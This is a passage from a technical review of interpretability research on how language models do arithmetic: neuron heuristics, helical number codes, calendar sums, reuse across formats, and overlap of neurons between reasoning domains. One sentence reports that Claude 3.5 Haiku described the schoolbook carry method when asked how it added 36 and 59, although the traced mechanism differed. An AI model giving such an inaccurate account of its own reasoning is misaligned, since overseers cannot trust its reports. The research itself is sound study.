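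To test whether the model relies on such rules, the researchers switched off all neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy fell more on problems that the rule covered than on others. The average drop was 29 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 95%, so the remaining rules often still produced the right answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that covered the same problem lowered accuracy much more. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

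Llama 3 8B had more relevant neurons, on average, for the problems it got wrong than for those it got right, so its errors did not come from a lack of relevant rules. But on the problems it got wrong, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Some neurons also failed to respond to inputs that their rule should have covered.

The four arithmetic operations do not use identical neurons. The average overlap between their circuits was 0.54, which means that two circuits of this size share about 70% of their neurons. Findings about individual neurons therefore carry over only partly even from addition to subtraction.

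### Numbers on a helix

A second group of studies starts from the way models represent numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition until it answered 99.7% of unseen sums correctly. They measured how much each attention block and MLP raised or lowered the score of every possible answer. These contributions form waves when plotted along the number line. A wave with period 2 raises the score of every second number, while one with period 520 raises the scores across a broad region.

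For 15 + 93, slow waves favoured numbers in the neighbourhood of 108, and fast waves picked out numbers with the right remainder when divided by 2, 5 or 10. Zhou and colleagues tested the two kinds by filtering them out of the attention blocks, the MLPs or both:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (approximate size) | 99.1% correct | 35.9% | 5.9% |
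| Fast (periods of about 10 or less) | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this split. Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but usually kept the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention blocks, the answers were off by less than 6.

The periodic code comes from pretraining on ordinary text. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on sums alone, it developed no high-frequency components. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2 small reached only 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when it started with the number embeddings of a pretrained model.

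Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined the circles with a straight line. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. According to their account, the model represents a number *a* with nine values:

*a*, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A line and one circle together make a helix, like a coiled spring, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix. To test it, they fitted the nine values to GPT-J's activations at the first operand and patched in the fitted version instead of the real activation. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 3.1 for a fit that used powers of *a* instead of circles.

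The circles make GPT-J's number representations more precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark also fitted a straight line to these representations. The fit was nearly perfect, but adding positions along the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. On the line, 95 is very close to 94 and 96, so a small error changes the answer. On the circle of period 2, those neighbours are on the opposite side from 95.

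Adding 36 and 59 on the helix means adding their angles on each circle:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiples of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

The straight-line part separates 95 from 195. The circle of period 100 handles the units and tens digits together, so no step carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

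In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of the two operands, *a* and *b*, to the last token. MLPs 14 to 18 produce the helix of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. The model needed only about 1% of the neurons to complete 80% of the prompts. Replacing these neurons' inputs with periodic formulas in *a*, *b* and *a* + *b* preserved about three quarters of that performance.

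Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm known from small networks. Their evidence for its central step, multiplying sines and cosines, is indirect. They found helices for the operands before this step and for the sum after it, but could not isolate the multiplication. The Pizza method also ends with the sum's position on a circle, so the output alone isn't enough to tell which method a model used. The helix of the sum also explained less of Llama's behaviour than of the other two models', and the researchers think Llama likely uses modified algorithms. In GPT-J, the helix described the operand less well when the task was integer division or multiplication by 1.5.

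### The two paths for 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic made the sum 36 + 59 a well-known example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute model with more interpretable units, used it to trace which units influenced the answer, and checked parts of the result by intervening on Haiku itself.

The researchers found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get roughly 92. The other handled the last digits, with units that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and favour answers ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which does not match what they had traced.

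The two paths resemble Zhou and colleagues' slow and fast waves, although the researchers used different methods on very different models. The paths also look like two kinds of heuristic, one for a range of results and one for a last digit.

### Rules or rotations

Nikankin and colleagues treat Fourier features as only part of a more complex mechanism, while Kantamneni and Tegmark present their account as a definite algorithm. But much of the evidence suggests that they are describing the same neurons at different levels. A neuron that responds to odd results has period 2. One that responds to numbers ending in 5 has period 10, and one that favours results between 150 and 180 may be responding to one peak of a long-period wave.

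In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, whose outputs lie along the directions that encode the sum. Switching them off cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When they kept these 28 and switched off all the other neurons in that MLP, accuracy was still 86%.

The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. One of the two neurons with period 2 is active when one input is even and the other odd, so it works like a parity rule. In the larger groups, each neuron contributes an arrow on its group's circle, with a length that depends on the neuron's activation. The sum of these arrows points to the answer's position, so the group performs addition on a circle even though each neuron alone looks like a narrow rule. Goodfire, the company where several of the study's researchers work, summarizes the study in *A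 Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026) and describes each circle as solving its own small addition problem.

The typical errors also fit both descriptions. More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers in Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests were off by exactly 10. Missed carries don't seem to be the cause, because answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to more than 10. On the helix, 85 and 95 have the same position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. In the bag of heuristics, every rule about parity or last digits that supports 95 also supports 85.

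Some differences remain. A rule for equal operands doesn't fit naturally into a circular representation, and some of the important neurons in Llama 3 8B have activation patterns unlike any that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. A neuron that took part in an exact rotation should respond to every input at the corresponding angle, but Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that don't respond to some of the inputs their pattern would predict. For addition of small numbers, most plausibly, many imperfect, mostly periodic neurons together approximate a rotation. Evidence for the other operations is weaker, because the helix fits them less well and Feucht and colleagues identified their neurons only on addition.

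### Differences between models

Most of these results come from a few models with 6 to 8 billion parameters that represent each small number as a single token. Two studies from 2026 compared models that differ in ability or origin.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which adds well, with GPT-2 XL, which adds badly. After each attention block and MLP, they converted the residual stream at the last token into a prediction, as if the model had ended there. In GPT-NeoX-20B, each operand was the top prediction after some attention block in nearly half of the prompts, but neither operand appeared among the top predictions after an MLP. With larger numbers, the correct answer started to rank highly after the MLPs of layers 35 to 40 and became a confident prediction only in the last layer, layer 44. They conclude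 that attention passes on the inputs and the MLPs combine them. They did not find this split between attention and MLPs in GPT-2 XL.

With only two models, it is hard to say what the difference means. GPT-NeoX-20B has about 13 times as many parameters, and a model that can't add has no working mechanism to split among its components. Zhou and colleagues' results also complicate the conclusion. After they trained the same GPT-2 XL to add almost perfectly, its attention blocks supplied much of the information about the last digit. Those blocks may have been passing on something earlier MLPs had computed. In GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark found five late heads that take the sum's helix from the MLPs and write it to the output. But Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiment can't distinguish such heads from heads that compute the remainder themselves.

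Baeumel and colleagues also found that in 64% of cases only one operand became a top prediction. They suggest that the model treats one operand as a function's argument and gradually transforms the other. However, their method detects an operand only when the residual stream encodes it in the same form as an output token. Nikankin and colleagues found separate attention heads for each operand in Llama 3 8B, so the second operand may have been present in a form the method misses.

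In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied number comparison in language models, using prompts such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:". They tested four models from the Qwen family and one each from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, all of which were at least 98% accurate on the task. They paired each prompt with a version that swapped the two numbers, which flips the correct answer between "Yes" and "No".

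In Qwen2.5-3B, two attention heads in layer 24 had by far the largest effects. In a plot of the model's activations along the two directions in which they varied most, prompts with the answers "Yes" and "No" were mixed together before layer 24 and formed separate groups after it. Pushing a head's output along the separating direction could flip the answer. The other Qwen models had one or two heads with the same function.

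In Llama 3 and Gemma 2, the two groups began to separate before the layer with the most influential head. The separation was visible by layer 13 in Llama, whose top head is in layer 15, and from about layer 18 in Gemma, whose top head is in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these models spread the comparison over many components. Their evidence is good for Gemma, whose top head restored only 8% of the difference between the two answers. It is weaker for Llama, whose top head restored 23%, compared with 9% for the next one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top two heads restored 22% and 13%. The timing is also uncertain, because a signal can be present in the activations without showing up in the two directions of greatest variation.

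In the Qwen models, however, attention heads write the result of the comparison, whereas late MLPs favoured the later years in GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit. The tasks differ, since the answer is a year in one and "Yes" or "No" in the other, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that late MLPs do the computation in general, even for numbers.

### What the accounts predict for other reasoning

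If the findings about arithmetic carried over, they would lead to four predictions about a problem such as "Every wug is red. Max is a wug. Max is".

**Late MLPs compute the answer.** The conclusion "red" should first appear at the last token, in MLPs from the middle of the model onwards. Stolfo and colleagues' second experiment would test this directly. A researcher could patch in activations from "Every dax is red. Sam is a dax. Sam is", which has different premises but the same conclusion. Patching the late MLPs should then have little effect, while patching the parts that carry the premises should still matter. The prediction fails if an attention head copies "red" from the first sentence and the MLPs add nothing.

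If a model does arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, a small share of its neurons should be enough for the task, and each should respond to a limited class of problems. Switching off the neurons for one class should mainly harm accuracy on that class. Accuracy should also depend on how strongly the relevant rules support the answer, not only on the number of logical steps.

Periodic codes could plausibly represent months, but not colours or invented animals. More generally, the model might combine a rough estimate with separate, finer distinctions, as it does with the size and last digit of a sum. Evidence of this would support the idea that arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning are organised in a similar way, but not that they use the same computation.

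**Attention mainly transports information.** A few heads should each bring one item to the last token, and that item should not depend on the rest of the prompt. Logic is a harder test of this prediction than arithmetic. In "36 + 59 =", the operands are always in the same positions, so a head can copy from a fixed place. If a prompt gives several rules like "Every dax is blue" and asks for Max's colour, the model has to find the rule for Max's kind before it can use the right colour. Heads that select the rule would be doing part of the reasoning.

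## Arithmetic mechanisms found again in other formats and tasks

The most direct way to test whether an arithmetic mechanism carries over is to find it in ordinary sums and then look for it in another task. Researchers have tried this with calendar questions, code, word problems and sums spelled out in words. These tasks all still involve calculation, so they are an easier test than a problem that doesn't, such as working out the colour of a made-up creature.

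### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 into February. It could instead have turned halfway round a circle of twelve months, much as small networks do modular addition.

The researchers tested the model on months, weekdays and the hours of the 24-hour clock, with ordinary sums for comparison. They used distributed alignment search to find where the calculation happens. This method trains on pairs of prompts to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry one quantity, such as the starting month. If the directions are right, swapping the activations along them changes only that quantity. For example, inserting the starting-month activations from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, which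 is two months after October.

At the last token, just before the MLP of layer 18, swapping the starting point or the number to add worked in 93% to 99% of tests on months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked far less often and swapping the answer began to work, so the MLP had apparently combined the two inputs. Ordinary sums followed the same pattern, but their two operands were harder to separate, and swaps succeeded only 62% and 64% of the time.

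The two kinds of task could still use the same layer for different computations, so Feucht and colleagues patched between them in both directions. First they inserted the activations for "6 + 8 =" into questions about months. If the model turns sums into months, it should answer February whatever the question was. Patches from sums produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each of months, weekdays and hours. For months, the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.

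Then they inserted the activations for "six months after August" into unrelated sums. Across all the month questions, the model gave the predicted number (here 14) in more than 60% of cases, including answers exactly 100 too high. These patches never made the model more likely to name a month. The answers that were 100 too high also fit a base-10 code, because 14 and 114 have the same position on circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds in these questions because the sums are always small.

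The second experiment is the stronger evidence against a circle of twelve. "Two months after January" and "fourteen months after January" both lead to March, so a mechanism that rotated around the year would end at the same point for both. When the researchers patched such questions into sums, the model gave 3 for the first and 15 for the second, so at layer 18 it had not yet reduced the total to a month.

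The model uses the same neurons to add in each case. Of the 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified on sums, 16 also met their criterion for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. Only one neuron outside the 28 met the criterion, and it did so for hours. The neurons with the longest periods mattered only for ordinary sums, which can exceed 100. The table gives the model's accuracy when the researchers switched off either the 28 neurons or all the others in the same MLP. For months, weekdays and hours, it covers questions that add no more than one full cycle.

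| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons left on | The 28 neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 95% | 86% | 24% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% |

The neurons process their inputs slightly differently depending on the task. Each neuron in this model computes two values from the incoming vector and multiplies them. In questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. In ordinary sums, both values depend on both operands.

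As a further test, Feucht and colleagues trained probes on sums to find the circles that encode the total, then used those circles to change the answers to the other questions. For example, "four months after March" gives a total of 7, or July, so moving the activations to the positions for 6 should change the answer to June. On average this worked for months, weekdays and hours, but the researchers had to make the inserted signal ten times its normal size, and it largely failed on some questions, including "three months after January". Other parts of the model probably also influence the answer.

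The model's mistakes fit the two-step account. It answered every month question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% when the total was higher and it had to wrap around to the next year. If the model worked by moving around a circle, four months after November should be no harder than four months after January. The earlier example of twenty months after October showed that the model can reach the right total and still name the wrong month.

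The results for weekdays are less consistent. When the researchers patched weekday questions into sums, the results made sense only if Monday counted as 5. When they steered the model's answers with the probes, the best results came from counting Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They have no good explanation for this difference, although switching off the 28 neurons clearly harms the model's answers about weekdays. They also studied only one model, asked only about moving forward in time, and did not work out how the model converts 14 into February. That conversion depends on the calendar rather than on addition, so understanding it would reveal more about how the model combines arithmetic with other knowledge.

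### Why the circle of months was misleading

Earlier work had given good reason to expect a rotation. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange months and weekdays in order around a circle. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a large set of directions with few active at once, to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for groups of directions that belong together. Some of these groups formed circles of months or days.

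Engels and colleagues also intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and concluded that the circles are the basic unit of computation when the models add days or months. This seemed to match the Clock algorithm in small networks.

Feucht and colleagues found the circle in Llama 3.1 8B at the word "August" throughout the model, but not where the addition happens. At the last token, where the model combines August with six, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the MLP that does the adding. The model seems to use the circle to store months before and after the calculation.

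The two sets of results may be compatible. Moving "August" to another place on its circle could make the model read it as a different month and change the answer, even if the model then converts that month to a number and adds in base 10. An intervention on the input can therefore show that the model uses the circle without showing that it adds by rotating around the circle.

Later work raises further doubts about inferring a model's computation from the shape of its activations. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early activation around the weekday circle in equal steps. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly between days, as if there were seven separate states. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but adding a time of day to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases like "very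 rainy" did. Moving the activation along the circle also had almost no effect when the model had to predict an hour.

This suggests that positions between the days have little meaning in the model, but it doesn't rule out rotation, since adding whole days would require only seven positions. Gupta and colleagues also point to research in which regularities in text produce this kind of geometry. A model might arrange months in a circle just because neighbouring months occur in similar contexts. Finding circles in another kind of reasoning would therefore be weak evidence of an arithmetic mechanism unless an intervention showed how the model uses them.

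### Symbols, code and word problems

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same problems as bare symbols, Python code and short stories. The format greatly affected accuracy. Llama 3 8B solved 97% of a set of multiplications in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in stories.

For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer at the last token. They used attribution patching to find candidates and activation patching to rank them more accurately. The three lists overlapped most when each contained only the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and overlapped less as more were added. The most important neurons are thus more likely to be shared by all formats, while the less important ones tend to be specific to one.

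The shared neurons were enough for most of the computation in these layers. The researchers took the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer in each format, kept those common to all three, and replaced the activations of all other late-layer neurons with averages. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness came close to that of the full model. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Replacing only the shared neurons quickly damaged the calculation, while replacing the same number of random ones had little effect.

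Many of the neurons shared by all three formats did not follow the same set of rules in each. Naganna and colleagues classified the neurons by the rule types found in the bag of heuristics. In Llama 3 8B, 54% of the shared addition neurons had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, and the average over the four operations was 31%. An exact match is a strict standard, because one neuron can follow several kinds of rules, and the sets for any two formats had an average overlap of 0.75.

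Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. When the failure was in the symbolic format, this corrected more than 97% of addition and subtraction errors and 80% to 85% of multiplication errors. Copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none. They conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from the use of a different circuit.

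The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The copied activations came from layer 16 onwards, and a probe could usually decode the answer from the residual stream by layer 19, so many of the patched neurons may already have been carrying the finished answer. Inserting that answer would correct the output regardless of what had gone wrong earlier. The experiment shows that the model can use these activations in either format, but it does not show what caused the original error.

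Some parts of the mechanism may carry over without others. The study examines neurons, but not the attention heads or earlier layers. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier research on a small set of attention connections that bring the operands to the last token in direct arithmetic. Those connections were not enough for word problems or code, where the model first has to work out which numbers to use and what to do with them.

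A model can also use addition in text that doesn't ask for a sum. The Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced 36 + 59 found that a unit for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in other contexts, including citations of academic journals. If a journal published its first volume in 1960 and one volume a year after that, volume 36 appeared in 1995, or 1959 + 36. The model can therefore use addition to predict the year that follows the volume number in a citation, so the format is different but the prediction still depends on a sum.

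### From digits to number words

A model may fail at arithmetic in a new format because it doesn't reuse a mechanism it already has. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, using 13 models from six families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They wrote 2,000 addition and subtraction problems in digits ("44 + 22 ="), English ("forty-four plus twenty-two equals"), Spanish and Italian. Some problems had three numbers, and half required a carry.

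For each model and format, they used attribution patching to find the most important 1% of MLP neurons at the last token. They measured each neuron's effect on the model's own answer, not on the correct one, because many answers in the verbal formats were wrong. They then compared each verbal circuit with the same model's circuit for digits:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
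|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

An overlap of 0.145 means that the English circuit shares about a quarter of its neurons with the digit circuit, while the Italian circuit shares about 13%. Two random selections of 1% of the neurons would share only about 1% of their members, so even the Italian overlap is far above chance.

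Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 in English and 0.58 in Spanish. In Italian it was 0.47, which was not statistically significant with 13 models.

de Varda and colleagues could also predict success on individual problems. For each one, they added up the importance of the neurons in the circuit for digits. When the total was low, the model almost always answered wrongly. When it was high, the model was more likely to be right but still often failed. Engaging the numeric circuit thus seems close to necessary for a correct answer, but not sufficient. In English, the measure had a significant positive correlation with success in 12 of the 13 models, with a median of 0.38.

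Low overlap could also be a result of failure rather than its cause. A model that can't interpret Italian number words will produce wrong answers, and the neurons behind a wrong answer may differ for that reason alone. To test this on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers built a circuit for each of the four formats, using problem sets on which the model had the same accuracy, 80%. Each circuit still predicted which problems the model would solve in every other format, so the predictions probably don't depend only on differences in difficulty. But when the researchers built the circuit for digits only from problems the model got wrong, it lost most of its predictive value, which means the useful signal comes from neurons that take part in correct calculation.

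They also replaced the estimates with real activation patching in all 13 models. As before, the models usually solved the problems on which the numeric circuit had the greatest effect.

The model's uncertainty about its next token predicted success slightly better than the circuit did in English (explaining 11.9% of the variation, compared with 11.0%) and much better in Spanish (20.4% compared with 5.3%). The circuit still added information that uncertainty did not provide, and it did at least as well as probes trained to predict correct answers. De Varda and colleagues note that they identified which neurons the formats share, but not what those neurons compute. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that the model reuses the same neurons across formats than that it reuses the same computation.

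### Different circuits for similar sums

Studies of larger numbers cast doubt on the idea of a single arithmetic mechanism that other tasks can reuse. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* examined Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, on 64 types of addition problem, one for each combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. It reports three broad groups with different sets of important attention heads: problems with operands of equal length, problems with one single-digit operand, and all the rest.

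When one number had a single digit, many more heads were involved if the longer number came second than if it came first. Some heads in the first and last layers were important throughout.

This study patched only attention heads, on the assumption that MLPs mainly store facts. Since other research places much of the calculation in MLPs, the differences may lie more in how Gemma gathers digits than in how it adds them.

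*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* studied the same 64 types in the same model but included the MLPs. The two studies have the same lead author, so the second is not independent confirmation. The second study scores the importance of every connection in the model instead of defining a circuit with a fixed boundary. It then measures how similar the rankings of connections are for two types of problem, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. A model is "stable" on a task if the average similarity across the task's subtasks is high.

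The number of distinct mechanisms depends on the similarity threshold used to link types. At a threshold of 0.6, the 64 types fall into about five groups, and at 0.4 they form one. Two types in the same group can still be dissimilar, because they may be linked only through a chain of intermediate types. The result is best read as a common core with large variations around it.

The variations affect accuracy. Swapping the two operands sometimes changed it by more than 20 percentage points. Adding one digit could also put a problem in a different group and sharply reduce accuracy. Results for sums like 44 + 22 may therefore not apply fully to eight-digit sums, let alone to other tasks.

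*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment on a one-billion-parameter Llama model in which addition accuracy still collapsed as the number of digits grew, despite better base-10 features. Circles that encode the last digit help a model add, but they don't give it a procedure for adding numbers of any length.

The stability measure can also be applied outside arithmetic, so the method carries over without the mechanism. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* used it on logical expressions in phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the answer, but the model used different circuits with and without brackets, and its accuracy fell by 40% when brackets were added. In expressions that mix "not" and "and", brackets can change the answer,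 so using different circuits is appropriate, and the model's accuracy was more consistent. A change of circuit is therefore a warning sign only when the two problems call for the same procedure.

### Calculating an answer and checking one

Small models often check a sum without doing the calculation themselves. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) asked four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters to judge whether short worked solutions to word problems were valid. A solution might contain "5 + 8 = 16" and then conclude that Jane has 13 apples.

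The models could detect many errors of this kind, though Qwen2.5-1.5B did so reliably in only about 60% of cases. The researchers traced the judgement to a circuit with fewer than 0.1% of the model's connections. It relied on attention heads, which they call consistency heads, that compare the digits of the calculated result with those of the final answer. In the example, these heads respond to the mismatch between 16 and 13.

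Such a comparison fails when the same mistake appears twice. If a solution contains "5 + 8 = 16" and the conclusion that Jane has 16 apples, the numbers agree. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly classified only about 12% of the test pairs with such errors, although all four models could calculate every sum when asked for the result. Patching six consistency heads with activations from a solution that contained only one of the two errors greatly improved detection, which confirms that these heads control the judgement.

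Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute the failure to the order of the layers. The heads compare the digits in the middle layers, but a probe could read the correct sum only in higher ones. To test this explanation, they added the residual stream from layer 22 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the sum is available, to layer 1. The model could then use its own result, and its accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with little loss on the simpler errors.

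The experiment used only sums of two single-digit numbers, and larger models may check their work differently. In the calendar questions, Llama 3.1 8B needs a total before it can name the month, so its addition neurons contribute directly to the answer. The models that checked the problem about Jane's apples, by contrast, did not need the total and compared digits instead. Arithmetic mechanisms have turned up again in other tasks where the model has to work out a sum to answer. None of these experiments tests whether the same mechanisms help with a task that requires no sum.

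## Comparisons of many tasks inside the same model

Researchers can locate the parts of a model that matter for many different tasks and compare them to learn whether the model uses its arithmetic parts on problems without arithmetic. This covers more kinds of reasoning than a search for a single mechanism, but it reveals less about each, because the comparisons mostly show which parts matter for a task rather than what those parts compute.

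### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Han and colleagues took the design of their comparison from neuroscience. Brain imaging suggests that people use one network of brain regions for language, another for reasoning about other people's minds and a third for predicting how physical objects behave. A fourth, the Multiple Demand network, is active in many difficult tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading computer code. Han and colleagues asked whether language models develop similar divisions without being designed to have them.

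The researchers tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on eight language tasks (mostly grammar), 20 formal reasoning tasks, nine physical reasoning tasks and nine social reasoning tasks. None of the tasks tested planning. For each task, the researchers used attribution patching to rank the MLP neurons at the last token and kept the top 0.1%, which is between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

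Two tasks from the same domain had an average overlap of 12.9%, and two from different domains had 3.0%. This means that tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, and tasks in different domains roughly 6%. Two random selections of this size would share 0.1%. Even tasks from different domains therefore share far more top neurons than chance would produce, though tasks in the same domain still differ in most of theirs.

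The researchers then tested whether the neurons affect the model's answers. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on a second task, replaced their activations with those from the second task's partner prompt. For example, they might take the top neurons for addition and, while the model reads "Ali just won the competition", give them the activations they would have if Ali had lost. If these neurons help the model infer Ali's emotion, it should be more likely to answer "sad". Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not.

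| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The ablation result for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The reverse comparison, in which the researchers overwrote other domains' neurons during social tasks, was not significant either (p = 0.146). The evidence for a separate set of social neurons therefore comes mainly from the overlap figures.

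The size of the losses also depends on the method. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the formal-reasoning neurons' values with those from the partner prompt lowered scores on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, but replacing them with average values lowered scores by only 8.0. Values from the partner prompt push the model towards a particular wrong answer, while averages only remove information. With both methods, though, the loss was at least twelve times as large within the domain as outside it.

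Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons could be responding to topics. To check this, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by shared neurons and, separately, by prompt similarity. The neuron-based groups matched the four domains much better, scoring 0.78 on an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, compared with 0.39 for the best measure of prompt similarity. Being in the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for prompt similarity. But the effect was weakest when they used the measure designed to match human judgements of sentence meaning (a coefficient of 0.14, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other measures). Some of the grouping therefore probably reflects what the prompts are about.

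Han and colleagues also repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small as a control, since it can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. Only the language tasks separated from the others. The researchers conclude that the divisions between kinds of reasoning appear only in models that can do the reasoning. However, GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning problem, so it barely distinguished them. A better control would be a model that can distinguish the two versions by meaning but can't do the reasoning.

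In the large models, the important neurons for all three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. This fits the finding that late MLPs matter for arithmetic and extends it to other domains, but only at the level of general organisation. The evidence is weak because the researchers looked only at the last token, where neurons in any task depend on information that attention has already moved there.

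### Arithmetic, logic and code in one group

The formal-reasoning domain pools nine arithmetic tasks, four logic tasks and seven on code and simple algorithms. Han and colleagues give numerical averages only for the domain as a whole and show individual pairs of tasks in a diagram. The 14.2% overlap therefore does not measure how much arithmetic shares with logic.

The average could be this high even if arithmetic and logic tasks were completely separate. Twenty tasks form 190 pairs, and only 36 of these pair an arithmetic task with a logic task. If those 36 overlapped by just 3.1%, the same as formal reasoning does with other domains, the remaining 154 would need to average 16.8% to produce the reported figure. That is quite plausible, since many of them compare one arithmetic task with another. The ablation average has the same weakness.

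The grouping by shared neurons is indirect evidence that logic belongs with arithmetic, because the groups nearly matched the four domains. But the index doesn't show whether the four logic tasks were among the tasks placed in the wrong group.

Han and colleagues state that mathematics and code share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do, but some of their code tasks contain arithmetic. In one, the model has to predict the output of a function that multiplies 4 by 4 and adds 3. The shared neurons could simply be performing the arithmetic, as they do in questions about months. Other code tasks, such as picking an item from a list, need little or no calculation, and separate figures for these would be more informative.

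The minimal pairs cause a further problem. The two prompts in an arithmetic pair differ in an operand, so the model has to do a different calculation, but in three of the four logic tasks only the question changes. For example, one prompt gives the premises "U or W" and "not U" in symbols and asks which is right, "not W" or "W", while its partner asks which is wrong. The inference is the same in both, so a neuron that only represents the conclusion W has the same activation in each and gets a score of zero. Attribution patching instead finds neurons that respond to "right" or "wrong", or that combine this word with the conclusion. The fourth logic task also keeps the premises the same, but changes "some" to "all" in the proposed conclusion.

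This could distort the comparison in either direction. Arithmetic and logic might share neurons for working out a conclusion, but the logic pairs wouldn't reveal them. Logic tasks might also overlap with one another mainly because they use the same question words. A pair such as "Every wug is red" and "Every wug is blue" would be a better test, because changing the premise changes the conclusion. Two of the physical tasks have the same problem, since they swap question words such as "easier" and "harder". The social tasks usually change the event itself.

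### A small subspace for logic

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, tested logic against arithmetic more directly. Instead of ranking neurons, they looked for a subspace, meaning a set of directions in the residual stream. Their method searches one layer at a time for the smallest subspace that is enough for a task. It uses two complementary interventions:

keep only the subspace: h → μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

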